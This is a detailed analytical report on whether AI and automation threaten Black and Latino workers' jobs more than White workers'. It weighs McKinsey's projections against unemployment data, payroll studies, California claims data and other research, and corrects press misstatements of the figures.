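| Black | 8.2% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Latino | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| White | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The Black rate had risen sharply before that, from 6.2% in January 2025, according to NELP's *December Jobs Report*, to 8.2% that November. Over the following year, the gap between Black and White workers shrank from 4.3 points to 2.9. If AI had been the main influence on the gap and had caused more job losses among Black workers than among White workers, the gap should have grown.

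Monthly rates for smaller groups are erratic, so one month's figure is weak evidence of a trend. Marketplace's *The labor market might be OK, but there are signs of stress* (2026) reports that the Black rate fell through the summer of 2026 and then jumped a full percentage point in September.

Unemployment can also fall without more people having jobs, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Across all races, the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000 in the year to November. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell because the labor force shrank by 1 million.

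The employment rate, the share of all adults who have a job, avoids this problem. It fell by 1.4 percentage points for Black women in 2025, to 55.7%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Black women suffered large employment losses in 2025*. It fell by no more than half a point for Black men and White women, and rose by 0.6 points for Latino women. College graduates and public-sector workers had some of the largest losses among Black women. McKinsey expects automation to displace mostly low-paid workers, so much of this decline seems likelier to have another cause.

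Unemployment figures also include many people who haven't lost a job. In the third quarter of 2026, 57% of unemployed Black people had quit, were returning to the labor force or were looking for their first job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by reason for unemployment, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The rest, who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, made up 2.9% of the Black labor force, compared with 1.9% for Latino workers and 1.7% for White workers. All three shares had fallen from a year earlier, when they were 3.4%, 2.3% and 1.8%.

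### Why can't these figures be assigned to AI?

The racial gap in employment is much older than today's AI. Black unemployment has usually been about twice White unemployment since the Bureau began publishing monthly figures by race in the early 1970s. In Gould's data, 73% of Black men aged 25 to 55 had jobs in 2010, compared with 86% of White men. Hiring discrimination, one of the gap's causes, also predates AI.

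Black workers' unemployment rate also responds more strongly to the state of the economy than the national rate does. Between January and November 2025, the national rate rose by half a percentage point and the Black rate by 2 points. Over the next year, the national rate fell by half a point and the Black rate by 1.8 points. AI was spreading throughout both periods, so it can't easily explain both the rise and the fall.

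Federal job cuts explain part of the rise in Black unemployment in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute reports that federal employment fell by 277,000 that year, and NELP blames the rise on the cuts and on the government's retreat from diversity programs and anti-discrimination enforcement. The direct effect of the cuts was probably modest. Even if Black workers had held a quarter of those jobs and all become unemployed, that would be about 70,000 people in a Black labor force of about 22 million, enough to add 0.3 percentage points to the Black unemployment rate. The rate rose by 1.3 points between January and December. Cuts at federal contractors could have added more.

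Immigration policy complicates the Latino figures in particular. Suppose 5 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed, and 2 of the 5 leave the country. The unemployment rate drops from 5% to 3.1%, although nobody has found a job. Stricter enforcement may also make some immigrants reluctant to answer government surveys.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts seem to be a more direct, though imperfect, measure of AI's effect. US employers cited AI in 116,175 job cuts announced between January and August 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). The firm, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, says AI was the most common reason given and accounted for about 22% of all announced cuts. The cuts attributed to AI equal only about one for every 1,500 people in the labor force. This total could be too high, because a company may blame AI rather than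 admit that sales are weak. It could also be too low, because companies that use AI to avoid hiring have no cuts to announce.

### What do payroll records show about young workers?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study updated in August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) mainly found reduced hiring. McKinsey's report cites the study as evidence of strain on new workers, according to Gioino.

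The researchers used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI language models could affect, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers then calculated how far the exposed jobs had fallen behind:

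Employment relative to less exposed jobs = 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace, which is not the same as a 19% fall. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before.

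Across all ages, the difference in job growth remained small in July. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP's research arm, that employment rose 0.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed.

### Is AI the cause?

Fortune (2026) summarizes other explanations that critics have proposed. Economists at Google pointed to higher interest rates. Others blamed remote work or excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that young people are struggling because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much.

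Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. In their main comparison, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Excluding technology firms made little difference.

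Education matters more, as adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But the adjustment could also hide a real effect of AI, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach.

Researchers also dispute the timing. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations had been declining since a boom in 2020, but reply that these occupations were back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

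A large government survey shows a much smaller gap, which is the most serious problem with applying the 19% to the whole country. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy.

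The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Black workers are overrepresented in health care and public administration, so the 19% figure may be especially unreliable for judging their prospects.

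### Does the effect differ by race?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers by age, sex and region in their main analysis, but not by race. They found steeper employment declines for young women than for young men. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. More than half of Black Americans live in the South, but the figure for that region covers young workers of all races, so the decline among Black workers there could be larger or smaller.

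One result suggests the effect could reach older Black and Latino workers. In occupations with few college graduates, employment in the more exposed jobs fell behind for workers up to age 30, not just those up to 25. Experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates, and most Black workers have no bachelor's degree.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, looked for AI's effects on employment in American Community Survey data from 2015 to 2024. They show that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Some measures use records of conversations with chatbots, whose users are far from typical workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude but 3.4% of US jobs, while food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs.

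Yin and Ogut repeated their analysis, changing only the source of the chatbot conversations. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. With data from business customers, higher exposure was associated with a rise in employment. They warn that rankings based on chatbot records can underrate the exposure of some occupations, because workers who seldom appear in the records may lack access to AI or be at risk of displacement.

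This criticism applies to Stanford's finding that young workers' employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude conversations for that comparison. Stanford's 19% figure uses ratings of tasks instead of chatbot conversations, so the criticism doesn't affect it.

### Have the occupations McKinsey names started to shrink?

The Stanford study is more informative about office work than about packing or dishwashing. Its highly exposed occupations include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, jobs that people mostly can't do from home. Among jobs that can't be done from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. This is consistent with McKinsey's projection that office support work will decline.

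Manual jobs mostly fall into the less exposed group, because language models can't do physical work. If robots were already replacing hand packers, employment would fall in the group that Stanford uses for comparison, and the measured effect of AI would be smaller. The ADP sample also underrepresents retail, hotels and restaurants, where many Black and Latino workers have jobs.

National industry figures are too coarse to test McKinsey's projection. In November 2026, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs and retail lost 6,000, while health care gained 17,000. These changes are in the directions McKinsey projects, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics classes them all as little or no change. Couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs that month after gaining 18,000 in October.

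Mail sorters have the most striking decline in McKinsey's projection, but even a clear fall in their employment would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The Postal Service handled about 213 billion pieces of mail in 2006 and about 112 billion in 2024, as people switched to email and online bills. It also used machines to read addresses long before ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of newer AI, researchers would have to compare the number of sorters per million letters at centers that installed it and at similar centers that did not.

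## Do other studies find the same racial pattern?

Some studies find the same pattern and others don't, mostly because they measure different things. Researchers who measure exposure to chatbots and similar software find it highest among Asian and White workers. Those who count every kind of automation, including robots, tend to find a higher risk for Latino workers and sometimes for Black workers. More recently, researchers have studied which exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs, and their clearest result so far concerns sex rather than race.

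### What do the studies measure?

*Generative AI* is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Studies of exposure to generative AI estimate how much of a job it could do, or how often people already use it for that kind of work. Studies of *automation risk* assess whether any computer-controlled machine could do the job. Studies of *adaptive capacity* estimate how well the people in an occupation could manage a move to another job if they lost theirs.

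The choice of measure changes which jobs look most threatened. Restaurant cooks have little exposure to generative AI because a chatbot can't cook, but some researchers give the job a high risk of automation. Software developers and secretaries are both highly exposed to generative AI, but developers have good prospects of finding other work, while secretaries usually have less in savings and fewer skills that other employers want.

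### Who is most exposed to generative AI?

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) wrote *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an economic research organization. They estimated each occupation's exposure to AI from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic had matched the conversations to 19,530 tasks in a federal database of occupations. Correcting and adapting existing software, for example, accounted for 2.68% of conversations. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns gave more weight to tasks that people do often, added up the tasks in each occupation, and linked the totals to a 2024 government survey that records workers' race, education and pay.

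Other research has found that White and especially Asian workers tend to work in more exposed occupations than other groups. Education probably explains much of the difference. About 30% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree are in highly exposed jobs, and more educated workers are also more exposed within each of the White, Black, Latino and Asian groups.

The Pew Research Center reached a similar result in 2023 with a different method. According to Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, its researchers used their own judgment to rate how much AI would affect broad work activities, such as analyzing data. Pew found that 13% of Hispanic workers were in the most exposed jobs in 2022 and 34% were in the least exposed. Black workers were also more likely to be in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed, by about 10 percentage points.

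The two methods' results differed most for driving and operating machinery. Pew expected AI to affect this work heavily, but none of the Claude conversations concerned it. Truck drivers don't need a chatbot to drive, but other kinds of AI may eventually automate driving. This difference affects the racial comparison because Black workers are more likely than White workers to have transportation jobs.

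In March 2026, two economists at the AI company Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, reported that people in the occupations most exposed to AI were more likely to be White or Asian, had more education, and earned more than people in occupations with no exposure.

Claude conversations are an imperfect guide to the whole economy. About 20% of them relate to college teaching, partly because the survey combines 37 teaching occupations into one. Software developers also use Claude unusually often. Both biases probably make highly educated work look more exposed than it is. However, Pew's study found the same racial pattern without using chatbot records.

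High exposure to AI can be good or bad for a worker. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that wages tend to be lower where people use AI to automate tasks and higher where they use it to support their own work. They also warn that college graduates could lose the most money if AI displaces them, because their current jobs pay much more than the less exposed jobs they might move to.

### What do California's unemployment claims show?

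Exposure scores don't measure actual job losses, so *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) combines them with claims for unemployment benefits. People who file a claim choose their former occupation from a menu. The researchers, most of them at the California Policy Lab, a University of California institute, used this occupation to give each claim an exposure score and classed the top quarter as highly exposed. Their main score depends on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes.

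Through May 2026, the researchers found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. Highly exposed jobs accounted for 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, but they don't consider the increase statistically significant. Claims did rise among college graduates in exposed jobs, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in industries with many technology firms.

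In the technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues compared each racial group's claims from highly exposed jobs with their level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The trend was similar for most groups, including Black, Hispanic and White workers. The exception was Asian workers, whose claims had risen more than 25% by July 2023 and were still elevated in May 2026.

AI may have contributed to that rise, but technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Claims from Asian workers in jobs with low exposure rose too, though by less, which is hard to attribute to AI. The difference between Asian workers and other groups also shrinks when the researchers measure exposure by Claude use.

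These results don't contradict McKinsey's projection. The California scores cover language models, so truck drivers and nursing assistants get low scores, and a robot that replaced warehouse workers would not show up as AI-related job loss. Unemployment claims also leave out people whom employers never hired. Immigrants without permission to work can't claim benefits, so the data miss some Latino workers who lose their jobs.

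The claims data also combine very different occupations. One category includes both bookkeeping clerks, with an exposure score of 0.80, and stock clerks, with a score of 0.18. Everyone in the category gets its average score of 0.53, which is above the 0.49 cutoff for high exposure. Black workers are underrepresented among bookkeeping clerks and overrepresented among stock clerks, so combining the two could hide a racial difference.

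### Where does the figure of 8.4 million Latino jobs come from?

*La inteligencia artificial amenaza 8.4 millones de empleos hispanos* (Martínez, 2026), an article in the New York newspaper *El Diario*, reported that 8.4 million Latino workers are in occupations at high risk of automation, or 29% of the Latino workforce, the highest share of any racial group. Martínez attributes the figure to 2023 data from the Latino Data Hub, a project of the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute. The institute's similar brief on Arizona pools five years of Census Bureau survey data, through 2023.

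For its California report, *On the Frontlines* (Galdámez, Zong and colleagues, 2025), the institute started with risk scores by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. Experts at a workshop in Oxford had judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of various jobs. Frey and Osborne used an algorithm to extend those judgments to about 700 occupations, giving each a probability of automation. A score of 0.70 or more counts as high risk. The UCLA researchers matched the scores to census data and studied the state's 20 largest high-risk occupations.

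The national figure probably relies on the same scores. If so, *El Diario*'s headline that AI threatens the 8.4 million jobs is misleading. Frey and Osborne published the scores in a journal in 2017 but first circulated them in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Galdámez and colleagues acknowledge that technology has changed a lot since then. They also note that newer research looks at tasks instead of whole jobs and concludes that people will more often work alongside machines than lose their jobs to them. They used the scores because they are freely available and other researchers have applied them in many settings.

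UCLA's 29% includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, so it isn't comparable with McKinsey's projection that roughly 8% of Latino workers would need a new occupation. If demand for cooks fell by a tenth, McKinsey would count a tenth of cooks. UCLA's method would count all of them, whether demand fell or grew.

In California, Latino workers made up 38% of all workers but 52% of the 4.5 million people in the 20 high-risk occupations. White workers made up 36% of all workers and 26% of those at high risk. From these shares, we can calculate how much likelier a Latino worker was than a White worker to have a high-risk job:

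(52 ÷ 38) ÷ (26 ÷ 36) = 1.9

Latino workers were therefore about 90% likelier than White workers to be in high-risk jobs. Galdámez and colleagues describe Latino workers as the only overrepresented group, because Black workers' share of high-risk jobs matched their share of the workforce. But White workers were underrepresented, so Black workers were roughly 40% likelier than White workers to have a high-risk job. The 40% figure is imprecise because Black workers are a small part of California's workforce and the published shares are rounded.

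UCLA finds a much larger gap between Latino and White workers than McKinsey's 20%, partly because the two disagree about outdoor work. UCLA's high-risk list includes landscapers, farmworkers and construction laborers, and 76% of California's construction laborers are Latino. McKinsey, however, expects demand for construction workers to grow.

According to *Millions of Latinos at risk of job displacement by automation* (2020), a news report, a UCLA institute had earlier estimated that 7.1 million Latino workers in six states were at high risk of displacement, almost 40% of the Latino workforce there. The later 29% estimate covers the whole country, so the difference doesn't show that the risk has fallen.

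### Do Black workers face a higher automation risk?

The evidence for a higher risk among Black workers is weaker. The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies is a Washington think tank that studies policy affecting Black Americans. According to its *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026), Black workers are overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation and underrepresented in the lowest-risk careers.

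Black workers were overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations, only slightly more than half. If a coin toss decided each occupation, the total would reach 17 or more about 29% of the time. The Joint Center reports that Black workers make up 13.7% of the workforce in vulnerable fields such as manufacturing, food service and security, compared with 12.3% of the general population. Their share of these jobs is 11% higher than their share of the population, but only 8% higher than their 12.7% share of all workers.

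These percentages don't measure risk in the rural South specifically. The evidence about that region comes from interviews, mostly in Alabama, with people at nonprofits that work in higher education, job training and technology, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Examines the Future of Artificial Intelligence for the Black Rural Workforce* (2026). The interviewees described Black rural workers as curious about AI but wary of its effects on the environment and the local economy. Interviews like these can reveal what communities want and fear, but not how many jobs are at risk.

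### Which exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs?

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, created an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover 96% of the workforce. It has four equally weighted components:

Average score = ¼ × (savings + transferable skills + local job density − share of workers aged 55 or over)

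They measure each component by how far the occupation is from the average, in standard deviations. They then rank the occupations from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.75 means higher capacity than 75% of US workers have. *Savings* means money a household can use quickly, excluding its home and vehicles. *Transferable skills* measures how closely an occupation's skills resemble those of other occupations, with extra weight for growing occupations.

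This index includes savings and location, which McKinsey leaves out when it grades pathways. But unlike McKinsey's skill overlap, its measure of similarity between two occupations is the same whichever one a worker is leaving.

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) combined the index with exposure to language models in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Of those 6.1 million, about 5 million are office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries, and about 86% are women.

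Neither publication breaks the 6.1 million down by race, but the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, has published figures by race and sex for vulnerable occupations in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026). Workers in these occupations have high exposure to AI and little ability to adapt, according to WIA Report's *Research Finds Women Are the Vast Majority of Workers in AI-Vulnerable Industries*.

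Women hold 83% of the jobs in the 15 most vulnerable occupations but make up 47% of the workforce, HR Dive reports. Their share of these jobs is therefore about 1.8 times their share of the workforce. The ratio is nearly 2 for White women and Latinas and a little over 1.5 for Black women, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families. Black women are thus overrepresented in these jobs, but less so than White women.

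Secretarial work helps explain why. About 73,000 fewer Black people work as general secretaries than their share of the workforce would predict. Black workers are overrepresented in another vulnerable occupation, interviewing applicants for government programs, but only by about 36,000 people.

The index gives everyone in an occupation the same savings score. Because it does not account for the racial wealth gap, it probably overstates Black workers' capacity to adapt relative to White workers'.

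It also leaves out some obstacles that affect many Latino workers. Galdámez and colleagues report that 31% of employed Latinos in the United States have limited English, which rules out many online courses. In California's high-risk occupations, 21% of Latino workers lack high-speed internet at home. Older workers usually find it harder to start a new career, but 22% of these Latino workers are under 25, compared with 16% of all employed Latinos in the state.

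Manning and Aguirre's count of 6.1 million workers also excludes those whom only robots might displace. For example, it omits a hand packer with no savings, because language models can do little of her work.

### How do the results compare?

| Source | Measure | Technologies | Data | Racial finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns | Exposure | Generative AI | Claude conversations, 2024 national survey | Asian and White workers more exposed |
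| Pew Research Center | Exposure | AI in general | Researchers' ratings, 2022 jobs | Black and Hispanic workers more often in the least exposed jobs |
| Hyman and colleagues | Unemployment claims from exposed jobs | Language models | California claims to May 2026 | Similar trends, except for a rise among Asian workers |
| Galdámez and colleagues | Automation risk | Computer-controlled equipment | Oxford risk scores, 2018–22 census survey | Latino workers overrepresented in California's high-risk jobs |
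| Joint Center | Automation risk | AI and other automation | Black workers' share of vulnerable occupations | Black workers slightly overrepresented |
| Goldman and colleagues | Exposure and low capacity to adapt | Language models | Women's share of 15 occupations | White women and Latinas more overrepresented than Black women |
| McKinsey | Need for a new occupation by 2035 | AI, other software and robots | Projected labor demand, census survey | Black and Latino workers about 20% likelier than White workers |

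None of the other sources confirms the 20% figure, and only McKinsey allows for new demand. The UCLA report supports a higher risk for Latino workers, but its gap is much larger than McKinsey's and relies on old scores. The Joint Center's figures point in the same direction as McKinsey's for Black workers, but the difference is small.

### How can a group have less exposure but more displacement?

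Whether a study finds the same racial pattern depends partly on whether it includes robots. Latino workers do more physical work than White workers, and a study of chatbots leaves out most of that work. Goldman and colleagues make a similar point about women, noting that existing research examines generative AI and that robots may affect workers differently.

The rest of the answer depends on what employers do with the time automation saves. The table below uses McKinsey's displaced shares and assumes, as before, that automation covers 55% of each group's hours. The split between software and robots is invented.

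| Per 100 hours worked | White workers | Latino workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours automated by software | 40 | 35 |
| Hours automated by robots | 15 | 20 |
| All automated hours | 55 | 55 |
| Displaced share of automated hours | 37% | 41% |
| Hours displaced by software | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Hours displaced by robots | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| All displaced hours | 20.4 | 22.6 |

In this example, a study of software alone would find that Latino workers have less exposure than White workers and lose slightly fewer hours. Adding robots raises Latino workers' automated hours to the same level as White workers', so each group would lose 20.4 hours if employers displaced 37% of the automated hours in both. Latino workers instead lose more because a smaller share of their automated work leads to augmentation.

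AI could therefore change White and Asian workers' jobs most, as an exposure study may find, while Black and Latino workers are more likely to have to leave theirs, as McKinsey projects.

### How reliable is this kind of research?

TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers and tenants, reviewed 28 of the publications on AI and jobs that news and opinion articles cite most. In TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a website from 2026, the group sorted them by their conclusions:

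| Conclusion | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement | 13 |
| It is unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs | 13 |
| New jobs and opportunities will offset any displacement | 2 |

More than half of the 13 studies that predict or find significant displacement used an AI model to decide which tasks AI could do, in some cases the same tool the researchers were assessing. TechEquity also objects that exposure studies treat a job as a list of separate tasks, although the tasks often depend on each other. It says these studies also assume that employers will replace a worker whenever AI can do her tasks, and argues that they can't separate the effect of AI from other reasons for layoffs. In its view, the most rigorous studies are also the least certain.

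TechEquity's website encourages workers to see AI's effects as a choice companies make, and it calls the idea that the technology is unstoppable convenient for those companies. This message gives TechEquity a reason to favor studies that find the future uncertain. It is also less cautious about its own claims. It states that many layoffs blamed on AI had nothing to do with machines replacing workers, though it criticizes other researchers for not separating those causes.

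The 13-to-13 count doesn't measure the balance of evidence either. Journalists tend to cite dramatic findings, so the 28 studies aren't a representative sample, and TechEquity didn't set out to compare racial groups.

Its criticism of the methods still applies to several of the studies in this section. Hyman and colleagues use the same ratings of what language models can do as Manning and Aguirre. People made the ratings, and ChatGPT broke ties when they disagreed. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns rely on Claude conversations, as do Anthropic's economists. Studies that share data are likely to reach similar results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had gathered its own. The ratings also don't closely match the measure based on Claude conversations. Hyman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the two across occupations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

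Racial comparisons depend most on whether one assumes that workers lose their jobs if AI can do their tasks. Under that assumption, exposure scores imply that Asian and White workers face the greatest threat. McKinsey instead judges which tasks employers will stop paying people to do, so the racial gap it projects depends on how good that judgment is.

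## How do McKinsey's earlier projections by race compare, and how have they fared?

McKinsey's 2019 and 2026 projections both put Latino workers at the highest risk, followed by Black, White and Asian workers. The gap between Black and White workers was 3% in the 2019 projections and about 20% in the 2026 ones, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier projections run to 2030 or later, so nobody can judge them fully yet. So far, employment has moved as McKinsey expected in some occupations and not in others.

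### What did McKinsey project in 2019?

*The future of work in black America*, a McKinsey article, was published in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. It estimated that automation could displace 25.5% of Latino workers' jobs between 2017 and 2030, compared with 23.1% for Black workers, 22.4% for White workers and 21.7% for Asian workers. The estimates count jobs as full-time equivalents and use the midpoint of several scenarios.

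McKinsey expected the most displacement in office support (36%), food services (35%) and production work (34%). Black workers were overrepresented in all three fields, but by no more than 1.4 percentage points, which helps explain why their overall displacement rate was close to White workers' rate.

The gap between Black men (24.8%) and Black women (21.6%) was over four times the gap between Black and White workers. Black women had a lower rate than White workers as a whole, which McKinsey attributed largely to Black women's jobs in health care.

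### Does the 2019 article support a "10%" higher risk?

Press accounts made the racial gap look larger. In *African American workers could be badly hit by automation*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Akhtar wrote that automation would disrupt 22% of all jobs. She put the figure for Black workers 10% higher, at 4.5 million jobs.

McKinsey's published rates don't support this:

23.1 ÷ 22.4 = 1.03

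Black workers' risk was therefore 3% higher than White workers'. Akhtar compared Black workers with the whole workforce, which makes the gap even smaller because Latino workers' higher rate raises the average.

The 10% figure seems to come from the 4.5 million figure. McKinsey counted about 18.65 million Black workers in its article, and 4.5 million is 24.1% of them, which is 10% more than 22%. But the published rate of 23.1% gives only 4.3 million jobs. Akhtar may have used an earlier version of the results.

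McKinsey's own wording was confusing too. McKinsey wrote that the differences between the groups' rates "translate to a potential loss of approximately 132,000 African American jobs". Vanian (2019), in *A.I.'s Negative Impact on African-American Workers*, explained that this figure covers only the additional jobs that Black workers would lose because their rate is higher than White workers'. Black workers' total job losses would be more than 30 times as large.

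The 10% figure is still in circulation. A page on the website of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, quotes a headline that includes it (Morial, 2025, *Automation Threatens The Future Of Black Workers In America*). The page is dated June 2025 but describes the 2019 article as new.

### What changed in the July 2023 report?

In *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023) estimated the number of workers who would need a new occupation, rather than the number of jobs displaced. They projected 11.8 million such workers by 2030, or 7.5% of everyone employed in 2022.

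Women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation, because so many of them worked in office support and customer service. In 2019, McKinsey had found a higher risk for men, but it published that comparison only for Black workers.

Black and Hispanic workers were each 1.1 times as likely as White workers to need a new occupation. Ellingrud and colleagues linked much of the Hispanic difference to food service jobs. The ratio of 1.1 is rounded from a figure between 1.05 and 1.15, probably near the bottom of that range. Black workers made up 12% of those who would need a new occupation and Hispanic workers 18%, close to their shares of employment in 2022.

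McKinsey expected technology to take over 29.5% of work hours by 2030, up from 21.5% without generative AI. Fortune (2023) attributed the full share, rounded to 30%, to generative AI, which accounted for only 8 percentage points.

### Where does the $43 billion come from?

In December 2023, McKinsey's *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* warned that AI could close off routes to better pay. It estimated that, sometime between 2030 and 2060, generative AI could do about half of the "gateway" and "target" jobs, which pay more than $42,000 a year and don't require a degree.

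The article also found that 24% of Black workers and 20% of White workers were in occupations where technology could automate more than three-quarters of the work. The relative difference is 20%, the same as in the 2026 headline, but this is a coincidence, since the 2023 figures describe what technology could do, not how many people would need a new occupation.

The article's best-known figure is that generative AI could widen the wealth gap between Black and White households by $43 billion a year by 2045. McKinsey started with the roughly $7 trillion a year in value it expected generative AI to create worldwide, and assigned almost $2 trillion of that to the United States. It assumed nearly $500 billion of the US share would become household wealth, or $3,400 for each of the 143.4 million households expected in 2045.

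McKinsey's *Gen AI and the racial wealth gap* gives the last step. Black households would receive about $70 billion if they gained as much as the average household, but only $27 billion if they received the same share as they now hold of total wealth:

$70 billion − $27 billion = $43 billion

Black households would thus get about 38 cents for every dollar they would get if new wealth were divided equally. McKinsey's article misstates this as 38 cents "of every dollar of new household wealth", which would give them about $190 billion, far more than an equal share.

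The calculation doesn't depend on which jobs AI automates. Any other source of $500 billion in new wealth, such as an oil boom, would produce the same $43 billion if households shared it in the same proportions. The figure therefore illustrates how unequal wealth already is and isn't evidence that AI will displace more Black workers.

McKinsey projected that AI might widen the racial wealth gap by $43 billion a year by 2045, or about $2,100 a year for each Black household. Fortune (2024) wrongly reported that the gap could grow "to" $43 billion annually. The existing gap is already far larger, since the median White household has about $240,000 more than the median Black household. Axios' *Researchers warn AI could add billions to U.S. racial wealth gap* applied the $43 billion to every year of the next two decades, which would total $860 billion, but McKinsey calculated only the annual amount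 that AI might add by 2045.

### Can the figures be read as a trend?

| Published | What McKinsey measured | Period | Technology | Compared with White workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Jobs displaced | 2017–30 | Automation before generative AI | Latino 14% higher, Black 3% higher, Asian 3% lower |
| July 2023 | Workers who need a new occupation | 2022–30 | Generative AI and other automation | Black and Hispanic about 10% higher |
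| December 2023 | Workers in highly automatable occupations | Jobs held in 2022 | Automation, including generative AI | Black 20% higher |
| November 2026 | Workers who need a new occupation | 2025–35 | AI, other software and robots | Black and Latino about 20% higher |

The rows measure different things over different periods, so the rising figures in the last column don't establish that the gap is growing. The 2019 rates leave out new demand. For the parcel clerks in the earlier example, the 2019 method would give 35% of jobs displaced by automation, while the later method would give 20% of workers needing a new occupation. So the drop from 23.1% of Black workers' jobs in 2019 to an estimated 7.9% of Black workers in 2026 doesn't mean that their risk fell by two-thirds.

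The displaced hours estimated earlier from McKinsey's 2026 figures match the 2019 rates more closely. They range from 19.8% for Asian workers to 22.6% for Latino workers. On this measure, the gap between Black and White workers grew from 3% to 8%, while the gap between Latino and White workers shrank from 14% to 11%. Rounding alone could explain much of either change.

The July 2023 and 2026 projections both count people who need a new occupation. In 2023, McKinsey expected about 1.5 million people a year to need one. It now expects 1.1 million, even though its forecast for automation has risen from 30% of work hours by 2030 to more than half by 2035.

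This is likely because McKinsey now separates displacement from augmentation. In their 2023 productivity estimates, Ellingrud and colleagues assumed that automation replaces labor and does not otherwise improve performance. In the 2026 base case, only about 38% of automated hours reduce the need for workers.

McKinsey's explanation for the racial gap has also changed. In 2019 it attributed Black workers' higher risk to their being concentrated in occupations that were easier to automate. It now expects technology to take over a similar share of every group's work, and the gap in its projection comes from differences in how often employers then need fewer people.

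McKinsey's projections for transportation have also changed. Its 2019 article listed truck drivers among the workers most likely to be affected by automation. In 2023, Ellingrud and colleagues projected 9% growth in transportation services by 2030. In 2026, Ramírez and colleagues named transportation and logistics as one of the main areas of decline, although their category may not cover exactly the same jobs.

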